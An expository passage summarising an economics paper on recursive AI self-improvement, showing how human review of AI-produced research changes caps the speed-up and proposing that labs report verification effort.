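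Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a similar threshold and make a rough estimate. On their assumptions, progress would accelerate without any growth in outside inputs if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research effort by at least 15%. The index combines results from several benchmarks. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up from AI over a period in which the company's models gained 16 points. Since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4, that is roughly 9% per point, below the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also that the return per point is rising.

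Their model has no separate term for review. It treats human labour as one of several inputs that could become scarce, along with computing power and data. But one of its formulas applies directly. Suppose that a process has two necessary parts, with efficiencies *A*₁ and *A*₂, and that their costs add up:

1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

If producing a change and reviewing it initially take equal effort, eliminating the effort of production only doubles overall efficiency. If review initially takes a fifth of the total effort, efficiency rises fivefold. After that, only faster review helps. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates and then stalls because AI has not improved the remaining part of the work.

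They expect the largest gains from AI where results are easy to verify, such as making a model run more efficiently, and smaller gains where proper tests are expensive, such as new architectures. Algorithms and software could then advance quickly while abilities that are harder to check lag behind. Measuring that difference would require laboratories to report how much of their researchers' time goes into checking AI's work, and how many accepted changes still look like improvements a few months later. Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of its research work doesn't measure either of these.
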